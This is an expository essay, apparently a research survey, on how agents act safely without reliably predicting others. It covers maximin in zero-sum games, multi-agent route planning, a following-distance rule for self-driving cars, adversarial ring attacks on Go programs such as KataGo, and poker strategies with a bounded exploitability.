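*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also predicts its own actions. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about the environment and the other agents in it, but treats its own policy as separate. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour along with everything else. If the agent thinks that another agent resembles it, its own actions are evidence about what the other agent will do.

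This changes the answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent believes that the other player will match its choice with probability c, whether it cooperates or defects. With Dafoe and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating is worth 1 × c − 0.5 × (1 − c), and defecting is worth 0 × c + 1.5 × (1 − c). Cooperating is better if c is above two thirds, and an agent facing an exact copy of itself can take c to be 1.

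Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is good reasoning. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gains 0.5 whatever the other does, so under this theory the agent should defect. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, so under this theory it should cooperate with its copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

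They prove that embedded agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, provided those beliefs contain a grain of truth. To meet that condition they use reflective oracles again, so the same practical limits apply. Their agents also start by giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so an embedded agent expects other agents to resemble it to some degree before seeing any evidence.

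If that expectation is wrong and the other player defects, an agent that cooperates with its supposed twin gets −0.5. Even a correct belief that the players are similar may not be enough, because the agent still has to work out what follows from it. GPT-5.2, for instance, played Cat & Dog worse when it knew that its partner was an identical copy.

### What safe choice needs

The impossibility theorems show that no forecasting method works against every opponent, and that in some games perfectly rational players cannot accurately forecast each other. A safe choice often requires much less. The merging car only needs a forecast that correctly places the other driver's probability of yielding above or below its threshold, and a small error near the threshold adds little to its expected loss. For example, if the driver yields with probability 0.97, a forecast that is too low by 0.03 makes the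 car wait and adds only 2 to its expected loss.

Foster and Young's theorem also depends on a conflict of interest that most drivers don't have. A player in matching pennies loses by being predictable, but a driver who intends to yield usually gains if the merging driver knows it. This is why drivers indicate, slow down early and flash their lights. Such signals give both drivers a reason to stop reasoning about each other at the same point, though they don't remove the regress in principle.

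A driver who wants a collision benefits from being unpredictable. The car can protect itself by waiting, without working out what that driver expects it to do. If it can't tell such drivers from the rest, it can assume that they never yield and estimate only how common they are. Suppose ordinary drivers yield with probability 0.97 and one driver in 1,000 wants a collision. The overall probability of yielding is then at least 0.999 × 0.97, or about 0.969, and the expected loss from merging rises from 3 to at most 3.1. If one driver in 40 wanted a collision, that probability could be as low as 0.946, and the car should wait for any driver it could not identify.

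## Planning for the worst case instead of predicting

An agent doesn't need to predict what others will do if it can find a strategy that is acceptable whatever they do. Such strategies exist in two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. These games provide the strongest objection to the argument that safe action requires prediction.

### A guarantee against any opponent

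Players A and B each show heads or tails at the same moment. B pays A 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing if the coins differ. If A always shows the same side, B can show the other and pay nothing. If A instead chooses at random, showing heads with probability x, A earns on average 3x when B shows heads and 1 − x when B shows tails. These averages are equal when x is one quarter.

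| A's strategy | Average if B shows heads | Average if B shows tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heads half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Showing heads a quarter of the time is A's maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case average. If B also shows heads a quarter of the time, B pays 0.75 on average whatever A does, so A cannot guarantee more than 0.75, which is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value.

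A's guarantee holds even if B knows the probabilities A is using, as long as B can't foresee A's individual choices. Neither player has to work out what the other is predicting, so they avoid the regress that arises when players predict each other. The third premise of the argument is false for these games, because A can tell a good strategy from a bad one without ruling out anything B might do.

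A maximin strategy can still lose. B's best strategy in the coin game loses 0.75 per round on average, so Zhu and Lin's description of maximin in games such as Go and poker as a "never-lose strategy" slightly overstates the guarantee. Maximin also does not exploit the opponent's mistakes. If B always shows heads, A earns 0.75 per round with maximin but would earn 3 by predicting B correctly. A player can recover some of the difference by combining maximin with a model of the opponent.

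### Why other games have no such default

In a zero-sum game, an opponent wins by harming the agent as much as possible, so the worst case is a reasonable guide to how a skilled opponent will act. Most drivers, however, gain nothing from a collision. In the merge example, a car that plans for the worst case waits every time, even for drivers who yield 9,999 times in 10,000. Each wait loses 5, compared with an expected loss of 0.01 from merging with such a driver.

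The car could look for an equilibrium instead, but the merge example has more than one. Suppose, as before, that the other driver loses 2 by yielding, 100 in a collision and nothing by holding while the car waits. "Merge and yield" is an equilibrium, and so is "wait and hold". If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, the car merges, the driver holds, and they collide. This kind of mismatch can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player achieves the game's value against any equilibrium strategy for the other.

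Adding a third player weakens the guarantee, even if the payments still add up to zero. Suppose three players each show a coin, and any player whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three toss their coins independently, everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same randomly chosen side, the third player loses 1 per round on average and can't prevent this with any strategy. A player who plans for the worst case must therefore assume that the other two are working together.

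When an agent works with a partner, the worst case is a partner who sabotages the task. No policy does well with a saboteur, so testing an agent with one reveals little about the agent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore presents a way to find partners who expose an agent's weaknesses without sabotage. In Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together, a policy trained with copies of itself scored 240 with another copy, but only 4.6 with a partner that the method found. An agent that plans only for a perfectly matched partner, or only for a saboteur, is unprepared for the many partners in between.

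### Route planning among up to 50 agents

Zhu and Lin compared worst-case planning with prediction in a route-planning experiment. Agents start on random squares of a grid with a few obstacles, and each tries to reach its own goal. At every step, all the agents simultaneously move one square or stay put. Each agent can see where the others are but not where they are going. A planner's score is the number of steps it takes to arrive, so lower is better. A collision raises the score to the maximum number of steps allowed.

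Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners against three groups of opponents. Rational opponents headed for their own goals, though some ignored other agents and some made random moves. Malicious opponents sometimes chased the agent being tested. In the third group, every agent used the same planner.

The simplest planner takes the shortest path and ignores everyone else. Zhu and Lin's safe-agent first rules out any move that another agent could turn into a collision at the next step, then picks the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. An enhanced safe-agent also treats any nearby agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and plans around it. The belief-updating planner in the table below treats every empty square as a possible goal for the other agent, updates the probability of each goal after every move, and replans.

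These were the average scores over 500 runs with two agents on an eight-by-eight map:

| Opponent | Ignores others | Safe-agent | Enhanced safe-agent | Updates beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 7.25 | 7.33 | 4.95 | 4.76 |
| Malicious | 12.33 | 5.18 | 5.18 | 4.96 |
| Copy of itself | 9.19 | 9.96 | 5.98 | 4.96 |

Ruling out dangerous moves cut the average score by more than half against malicious opponents. Against rational opponents, the safe-agent did no better than a planner that ignored the other agents. It collided less often but sometimes failed to reach its destination.

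Suppose another agent reaches its goal and stops on the safe-agent's only shortest path. The safe-agent won't step onto the square next to the other agent, because the other agent could move there at the same moment. Staying put leaves the safe-agent four squares from its goal, while stepping sideways would leave it five, so it stays put at this and every later step. The score treats this much like a crash, so anyone who thinks a collision is far worse than a long delay would rank the safe-agent higher than the score does.

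The enhanced safe-agent avoids the trap because Zhu and Lin gave it the fact that other agents stop moving once they reach their goals. This one prediction lowered its average score against rational opponents from 7.33 to 4.95. The remaining gap between it and the belief-updating planner could be due to chance, against both rational and malicious opponents.

Prediction soon required too much computation. To look one step ahead exactly, a planner has to consider every combination of its own moves, the other agents' possible goals and their moves. With two agents on the small map, there are 5 × 30 × 5 = 750 combinations. With four agents on a 12-by-12 map, where each opponent has 85 possible goals, there are about 384 million. The belief-updating planner in the table was already too slow on that map with two agents. In a group of 50, a safe-agent only has to check each of its five moves against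 the five moves of each of the other 49 agents, or 1,225 pairs.

With 50 agents on a 32-by-32 map, the best belief-updating planner that could still run used its beliefs to sample 100 possible futures for each move. A collision on this map gave a score of 256, and the shortest paths averaged about 23 steps.

| Opponents | Ignores others | Safe-agent | Enhanced safe-agent | Samples futures from beliefs |
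|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 182.0 | 111.8 | 74.6 | 119.3 |
| Malicious | 193.7 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 132.9 |
| Copies of itself | 256.0 | 76.7 | 209.2 | too slow to run |

The safe-agent did much better than the sampling planner against malicious opponents. This may be partly because the planner's list of types contained only agents with fixed goals, so it had no type for an agent that was chasing it. The planner may also have used too few samples, since it took only 100 when the agents had about 10³⁵ joint actions at each step. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The safe-agent also did better against malicious opponents than against rational ones, probably because an agent that keeps chasing is less likely to stop in its way.

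The enhanced safe-agent did far worse than the ordinary one among 50 copies of itself. Its prediction was probably wrong in that crowd, because many of the agents that stood still were only waiting for a gap. Treating them as permanent obstacles would have sent agents into squares that a neighbour was about to enter. With two copies, the same rule had lowered the average score from 9.96 to 5.98.

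Even the ordinary safe-agent has no guarantee of safety beyond the next step. In a dead end with another agent beside it, every move, including staying put, could end in a collision. Zhu and Lin compare the safe-agent to a minimax search that looks only one step ahead and assumes the opponent will make the most harmful reply.

### Whether a list of possible moves is a prediction

The safe-agent uses no probabilities, but it relies on a list of what the other agents could do. A defender of the argument might call that list a prediction, since it restricts what the others will do. A fair test is whether the others could make the list wrong by choosing differently. An agent on the grid can't move two squares in one step, and a Go player can't play two stones in one turn. A planner can write down these limits without knowing anything about the opponent, because the environment sets them. But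 the enhanced safe-agent's extra rule is a prediction, because an agent that has stood still for ten steps can move on the eleventh.

By this test, A's maximin strategy in the coin game involves no prediction of B, and the objection succeeds. Maximin is harder to apply on the road, where often no action is safe against everything other drivers could do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. Any of them could swerve into it, whatever it does. The car could avoid such situations only by "staying in the parking lot".

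If every action has a terrible worst case, the choice can depend on details that hardly matter. Suppose the merging car must also allow for a careless driver behind it on the slip road who might fail to stop. The worst loss from waiting then rises from 5 to 105, while the worst loss from merging is 100. A worst-case planner now merges every time, even in front of a driver who almost never yields. It will choose sensibly only if someone removes the careless driver from the cases it considers, which means predicting that the driver behind will stop.

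A list like this still requires less than a forecast does. The car must decide whether to include a driver's failure to stop, but it doesn't have to estimate how often that happens. The drawback is that the car gives full weight to everything on the list and ignores everything else.

The main decision is then how long to make the list. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, study this for decisions such as choosing a medical treatment when a measurement may be off by up to ε. Their method finds each treatment's worst outcome over all values within ε of the measurement, then chooses the treatment whose worst outcome is best. They prove that raising ε can never improve the guaranteed result, because the larger range includes every case in the smaller one and may add worse ones. If ε is too small, the decision looks safer than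 it is. An expert sets ε, for instance a clinician who knows how much cholesterol readings realistically vary.

### Assumptions about reasonable drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, a way to choose which actions by other drivers a car should prepare for. It replaces the goal of never being in a collision with the goal of never causing one. The car prepares for the worst that other drivers might reasonably do, but not for anything beyond that. They base this on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

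Their main reason for avoiding statistics is that the probabilities are too small to measure. They put the human rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of driving, and think society will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software could introduce a new failure, so each change would mean starting the test again. They don't think simulation solves this, because a new policy may confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

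The simplest of their rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B, or zero if this is negative.

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The first three terms add up to the farthest it can travel before it stops. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at B, the hardest braking the rear car allows for.

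Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ at 1 second, a at 2 m/s² and b at 5 m/s². The rear car may then need 133.4 metres to stop, and the required distance depends on B:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 58 m |
| 8 m/s² | 77 m |
| 10 m/s² | 88 m |
| No limit | 133 m |

If B has no limit, the rear car must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that traffic couldn't flow normally under that assumption.

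The proof that the rule works is an induction over time, starting from a safe distance. If the distance later becomes too short, the rear car responds within ρ seconds and brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this, so there is no collision in the meantime, and the same reasoning applies the next time the distance becomes too short. The rear car can also consider each of the other cars separately, work out how hard it may accelerate given that car, and obey the strictest limit. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of cars, as it does for the safe-agent.

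The guarantee covers only front cars that brake no harder than B and don't reverse. If a car assumes B is 8 m/s² and keeps a distance of 77 metres, but the driver ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could need about 11 metres more than it has. A front car that hits a stationary lorry stops faster still. B is a prediction by the test above, because another driver can make it wrong. The problem of rare events also remains, because someone would still have to measure how often drivers brake harder than B to know how often the guarantee fails to apply.

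Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, which would give manufacturers a common standard and help courts decide who was at fault. But the limits would then partly be rules about how people ought to drive, and people sometimes break such rules. A car that relied on the official value of B might not be at fault in a collision, but its passengers could still be hurt.

Narrowing the list also makes merging possible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car must never make anyone else slow down, because such a car would block traffic, much like the freezing robot. A car can instead apply the distance rule to the driver behind the gap it wants to enter. If it merges at 25 metres per second while the driver approaches at 30, with B at 8 m/s² and the other figures unchanged, it needs about 94 metres between itself and that driver. With that much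 room, it can merge without estimating the probability that the driver will yield, because the rule assumes that any reasonable driver will brake within a second if necessary. Otherwise it waits. The list does not include drivers who accelerate into the gap on purpose.

Other work on driving relies on similar assumptions. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a method that calculates everywhere other road users could go in the next second or two, except through behaviour that would make them solely responsible for an accident. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the distance rule to systems that brake on behalf of human drivers. Its mathematical guarantees hold if every road user complies with the model.

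A guarantee can also depend on explicit forecasts of what people will do. In *FormIDEAble*, Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues (2026) plan for a rescue robot that finds an injured person and must either ask a nearby survivor for help or call a professional. The robot minimises its expected cost while keeping the probability of a safe outcome, such as help arriving in time, above a set level. It therefore needs to know how likely the survivor is to agree, which a program estimates from whether people in the emergency feel part of the same group. If the required level is 90% and the program estimates a 95% chance of agreement, asking the survivor may qualify as safe. If survivors in fact agree only 70% of the time, the plan can fall below the required level even though the calculation was correct. Lestingi and colleagues state that the guarantee holds under the model's assumptions.

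### Go programs that lose to weak players

Go is well suited to worst-case planning because its rules specify every possible move. A maximin strategy exists, but nobody can compute it because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. The strongest programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. They learn mostly by playing against themselves. The search is a kind of worst-case planning because it assumes strong replies from the opponent, but it relies on the network to evaluate the positions where it stops.

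These evaluations can be badly wrong. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe an adversary from earlier research that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo was searching 4,096 times per move, although 64 would have been enough for superhuman play. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Human amateurs can beat this adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on five other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

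The adversary had trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and while searching it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's reply to each move. This gave it an extremely good model of its opponent, which let a weak player beat a much stronger one that relied on general strength.

Self-play probably left the weakness in place because both players shared it. If neither copy can attack a ring, misjudging one never loses a game, so training doesn't correct the mistake. A program can become very strong against opponents like itself without coming close to the maximin guarantee.

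In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, by KataGo's developers, added positions with ring-shaped groups to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original adversary, but after further training with 8% of the computing power used to train the defended program, the adversary won 92% of its games. The second defence put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for that version, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 times per move. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The resulting program also lost to ring attacks, including the original one.

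Tseng and colleagues had ruled out the type of network as the cause, so they suspected self-play. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide some evidence that self-play isn't the whole explanation. They trained a network of the usual type on a million games between strong human players, and it had a 70% probability of falling for the attack in 24 games that the original adversary had played. Rings may also be too rare in human games for a network to learn about them.

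A network that alternated the usual layers with transformer layers lowered that probability to 24%. This network reads the board better, but it was tested against an attack that already existed. The two defences of 2024 that relied on extra training also did well against old attacks, and failed only against new adversaries trained to beat them.

KataGo has changed a great deal since then. Its website lists new, stronger networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports the later release of a transformer-based network that misreads complicated fights less often. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with the program's creator, still includes ring-shaped groups among the things Go programs struggle with. Nobody seems to have published a test in which a new adversary trains against the 2026 networks. The networks' ratings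 don't show whether such an adversary could beat them, because the ratings come from about two million games in which KataGo's networks played only each other.

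## Limiting the loss from a wrong opponent model

An agent that plays the best response to its model of an opponent gains the most if the model is right but may lose heavily if it is wrong. The adversary trained to beat KataGo, for instance, loses to human amateurs. A maximin strategy avoids that loss but does not exploit the opponent's mistakes. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors. An agent that plays each action a third of the time still only breaks even on average. Playing paper more often would win more if the opponent kept playing rock, but an opponent who expects this can switch to scissors.

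Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the loss from a wrong opponent model in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They watched each of seven poker programs play, typically for five million hands, and modeled it from how often it chose each action. They then computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game. They reported winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

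The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60, while a near-equilibrium program won only 93 from it. But the same response lost 701 to another weak program, A80, and lost 142 on average across eight opponents. Small errors in the model also reduced winnings. Two programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same equilibrium computation. The best response to one won 75 from the other, about 30% less than the response built for that opponent won.

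### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much more than the game's value a perfectly informed opponent could win against it. If v is the value of the game to the agent and u(σ, b) is what strategy σ earns on average against b, then

exploitability of σ = v − min u(σ, b), where the minimum is over every strategy b.

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this player, an opponent earns on average

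paper: 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

scissors: 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25.

The biased player's exploitability is therefore 0.25. An agent that knows about the bias can win 0.25 per round on average by always playing paper. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins every round. Against an opponent who either has the bias or always plays scissors, an agent that always plays paper wins more than it loses on average only if the probability of the bias is above 0.8.

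*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) proposed setting a limit in advance on how exploitable the agent's strategy can be. The agent then plays the strategy within that limit that does best against its model of the opponent. This is simple in rock-paper-scissors, but Johanson and colleagues found it computationally infeasible even in moderately large games.

### Restricted Nash response

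Johanson and colleagues solve a modified game instead. They suppose that someone has a model of a poker program and expects a new version to play 75% of hands the same way, but the designer may have changed the other 25% in any way. In the modified game, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The agent doesn't know which applies to the current hand. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response.

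If p is 0, the opponent is always free and the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy. If p is 1, the agent plays a best response to the model. For a model of the biased rock-paper-scissors player, the results are as follows:

| Value of p | Agent's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each action a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 0.67 and 0.89 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
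| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

With p at 0.75, the agent keeps two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the exploitability. It never plays scissors, which does worst against the model, but it plays rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors.

A simpler compromise is to toss a weighted coin before each round and play either the full best response or the equilibrium strategy. To gain 0.17 this way, the agent must choose the best response two thirds of the time. Its exploitability is then 0.67, twice that of the restricted Nash response.

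Johanson and colleagues prove that, for any p above zero, no strategy does better against the model than the restricted Nash response without being more exploitable. If such a strategy existed, it would earn more when the opponent followed the model, and at least as much in the worst case when the opponent played freely. It would therefore do better in the modified game, but the restricted Nash response is already a best response there.

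For each opponent, the poker experiments used a value of p that kept exploitability close to 100. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from A60, much less than 2,170 but six times what the near-equilibrium program won. It lost only 22 to A80 and won 78 on average across the eight opponents. The restricted responses were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. For the two similar programs, using the model of the wrong one now reduced winnings from 111 to 105.

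These limits on exploitability apply to the simplified game the researchers used to compute the strategies, and exploitability in full Texas Hold'em may differ. Liu, Wu and colleagues also point out in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022) that choosing p doesn't give the agent an explicit bound on its losses in advance, and that the method has to solve the whole game again whenever the opponent model changes.

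### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that plays many rounds can also use its results so far to decide how much to risk. In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm disproved their own earlier conjecture that no agent could exploit an opponent without putting the game's value at risk. Under their rule, an agent may play a strategy whose exploitability is no greater than what it has already earned, in expectation, above the game's value. If the opponent then exploits it, the agent gives back only earlier winnings, so its expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees.

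*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) explains that these winnings must come from "gifts". An opponent gives a gift by playing anything other than a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also forfeit a round, in which case it always loses 1 point. If it forfeits once, the agent has a credit of 1 and may risk it by playing paper in the next round. If the opponent plays rock, the credit rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the credit is gone and the agent returns to the equilibrium strategy.

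In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an opponent cannot give a gift, because every action breaks even on average against an agent that plays each action a third of the time. The rule therefore never allows the agent to exploit an opponent, even one who has played rock a thousand times.

Counting gifts is harder in poker because one hand shows only a small part of the opponent's strategy. The agent therefore counts the smallest gift consistent with what it saw, assuming that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that didn't arise.

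McCracken and Bowling had already proposed a looser rule that lets an agent exploit its opponent in rock-paper-scissors. In round t, their agent adds 1/t to the amount it may risk losing, whatever the opponent has done. Over 1,000 rounds these allowances add up to about 7.5, the most the agent can lose in expectation. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing.

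They tested the rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, all of which tried to predict their opponents. It significantly raised the scores of 15 and significantly lowered none. A player that chose at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, had placed 20th of 25 in the same competition. That strategy does not lose on average, but it is evidently a poor way to win a tournament that includes weak opponents.

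### Checking a strategy before playing it

In July 2026, Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, presented a method in which the agent measures the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. Their main test was Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent has a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, which is the most it may lose on average relative to equilibrium play. It works as follows:

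1. The agent starts with a very close approximation to an equilibrium strategy and records the opponent's actions. It groups similar situations together, such as all those in which the opponent has a pair and faces a raise. Leduc hold'em has 12 of these groups.
2. For each action in each group, it calculates a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes that action. It treats the opponent as having a weakness only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The intervals are wide enough that, under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, however often the agent checks.
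3. It builds a cautious model that includes only the smallest deviation consistent with each interval. Where it has found no weakness, it assumes equilibrium play.
4. It computes a restricted response to this model for some value of p. In this version, the opponent is partly tied to the model at every decision instead of for a whole hand at a time.
5. It works out the most that any opponent could win against the complete new strategy. The difference between this and what the opponent would win in equilibrium is the strategy's certificate.
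6. If the certificate is within the budget, the agent may play the strategy, exactly as checked. If not, it discards the strategy and tries a smaller p, returning to equilibrium play if necessary.

The agent repeats the procedure at six points during an 800-hand match. It can raise p by at most two steps each time, and only if each new strategy passes the check.

Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the opponent has raised in 60% of 400 cases. The method's formula gives an interval of about 12 percentage points either side of 60%, from 48% to 72%. The whole interval is above 40%, so the agent treats the frequent raising as a weakness. But its model is cautious, and increases the probability of a raise only from 30% to 48%, the lower end of the interval.

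### Results in three games

Li and Huang compared several rules in Leduc hold'em by playing ten matches against each of 24 opponents. Half of the opponents played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in every situation. One rule tried out a response in a tenth of hands and switched to it fully only after the winnings had confirmed that it worked. Another was the simple mixture, which played a best response to the same cautious model half the time.

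The gains below are in chips per hand above equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match:

| Rule | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Wait for full evidence | 0.034 | not certified |
| Simple mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

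Their method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for full evidence. The ratio makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the waiting rule gained little and lost to three opponents while testing suspected weaknesses. Their method won about 18% of what an agent with perfect knowledge could have won, and it profited from only 13 of the 24 opponents.

The simple mixture gained slightly more, and its results against these opponents would not have revealed a problem. But an opponent who knew its strategy could have won 2.04 chips per hand, nearly 14 times the budget. Even when the model is close to equilibrium, the best response inside the mixture is easy to exploit because it always picks the action that looks better, however small the difference.

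Most of the improvement seems to come from the restricted response, since fixing p at 0.5 worked nearly as well and happened to stay within the budget. In another test, a fixed p of 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248. Without the check, the agent could not have determined which values of p were acceptable.

The method also did better than waiting in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice, where it gained 0.181 per game compared with 0.031 for waiting. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, with five card ranks instead of three, it gained 0.008 compared with 0.002. The simple mixture exceeded the budget more than fourfold in Liar's Dice and tenfold in the larger Leduc game.

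Li and Huang then tested the guarantee against three opponents designed to break it. One recomputed its best response whenever the agent changed strategy. Another showed a weakness, waited for the agent to exploit it, and then punished the agent. The third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. In 36,000 audited hands across the three games, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the allowed numerical error of 0.005 chips.

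Against the opponent that kept recomputing its best response, the largest expected loss on any hand was 0.0633 chips, equal to the certificate at that moment. The same program without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand. When the opponent faked a weakness as bait, the average losses were 0.009 with the budget and 1.25 without it. The audit is mainly a check that the software works correctly, because the guarantee follows from a short proof.

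### Why the guarantee survives a wrong model

No opponent can win more than the certificate, B, above its equilibrium result, even if it knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's extra winnings are the agent's extra losses, so

agent's expected result ≥ v − B ≥ v − 0.15.

This calculation doesn't use the opponent model. The agent uses the model to decide which strategies to try, then tests each one against every possible opponent. If the model is wrong, the agent may choose a strategy that gains nothing or leads to a loss, but its average loss can't exceed the budget. This limit also holds if the agent's list of types omits the opponent's real policy, an error that can leave the agent falsely confident after Bayesian updating.

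In Li and Huang's method, errors in the confidence intervals affect the agent's gains but not the limit on its possible loss. This is a stronger guarantee than one that depends on the model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, for example, uses a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true strategy with high probability, so its agent earns at least the minimax value only with high probability.

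The agent can still lose money. At 0.15 chips per hand, the budget allows an expected loss of 120 chips over an 800-hand match, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows none over the match as a whole. The budget limits only the expected loss, so bad luck with the cards can make the actual loss much larger. The program takes v from an approximate equilibrium, and any error in v adds to the possible loss.

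### Small games and slow evidence

To calculate a certificate, the agent has to search the whole game for the opponent's best reply. In Leduc hold'em, where a player can face 288 distinguishable situations, the search took about three milliseconds and finding the new strategy took almost seven seconds. The fixed-bet version of Texas Hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and Jeary and Turrini put the two-player version without betting limits at 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Li and Huang leave certificates for games of that size to future work.

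Methods that scale to larger games give weaker or more conditional guarantees. Jeary and Turrini adapt the accounting of gifts to agents that know only an approximate equilibrium. Their method guarantees such an agent at least the worst-case result of its starting strategy, though that result may be poor. Liu and colleagues avoid solving the whole game by improving the agent's strategy only in the parts that play reaches. Their bound on exploitability loosens as the agent tries to exploit the opponent more, or as the opponent's estimated play moves further from equilibrium, and past a certain point there is no bound.

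Gathering evidence is also slow. An 800-hand match of Leduc hold'em provides between 40 and 155 observations for each group of situations. Even with 155, the confidence interval extends about 18 percentage points either way, so the agent can detect a deviation from equilibrium only if it exceeds 28 percentage points. The agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%.

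With a more sensitive test and longer matches, the method found weaknesses in more of the 12 opponents that deviated slightly everywhere:

| Hands played | Leduc hold'em | Leduc hold'em with five ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 2,400 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| 5,000 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Large mistakes can also go undetected if they occur in rare situations. In the five-rank game, Li and Huang created three opponents whose blunders would give a perfectly informed player at least 1.3 chips per hand. The method gained nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely.

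### Games where interests partly coincide

A limit on worst-case loss is much less useful outside zero-sum games. In the merge example, always waiting has a loss of 5, while merging with probability x has a worst expected loss of 5 + 95x. With a budget of 1, the car can therefore merge only about once in 95 attempts, however reliably the other driver yields. Merging every time would require a budget of 95, which would allow a collision every time.

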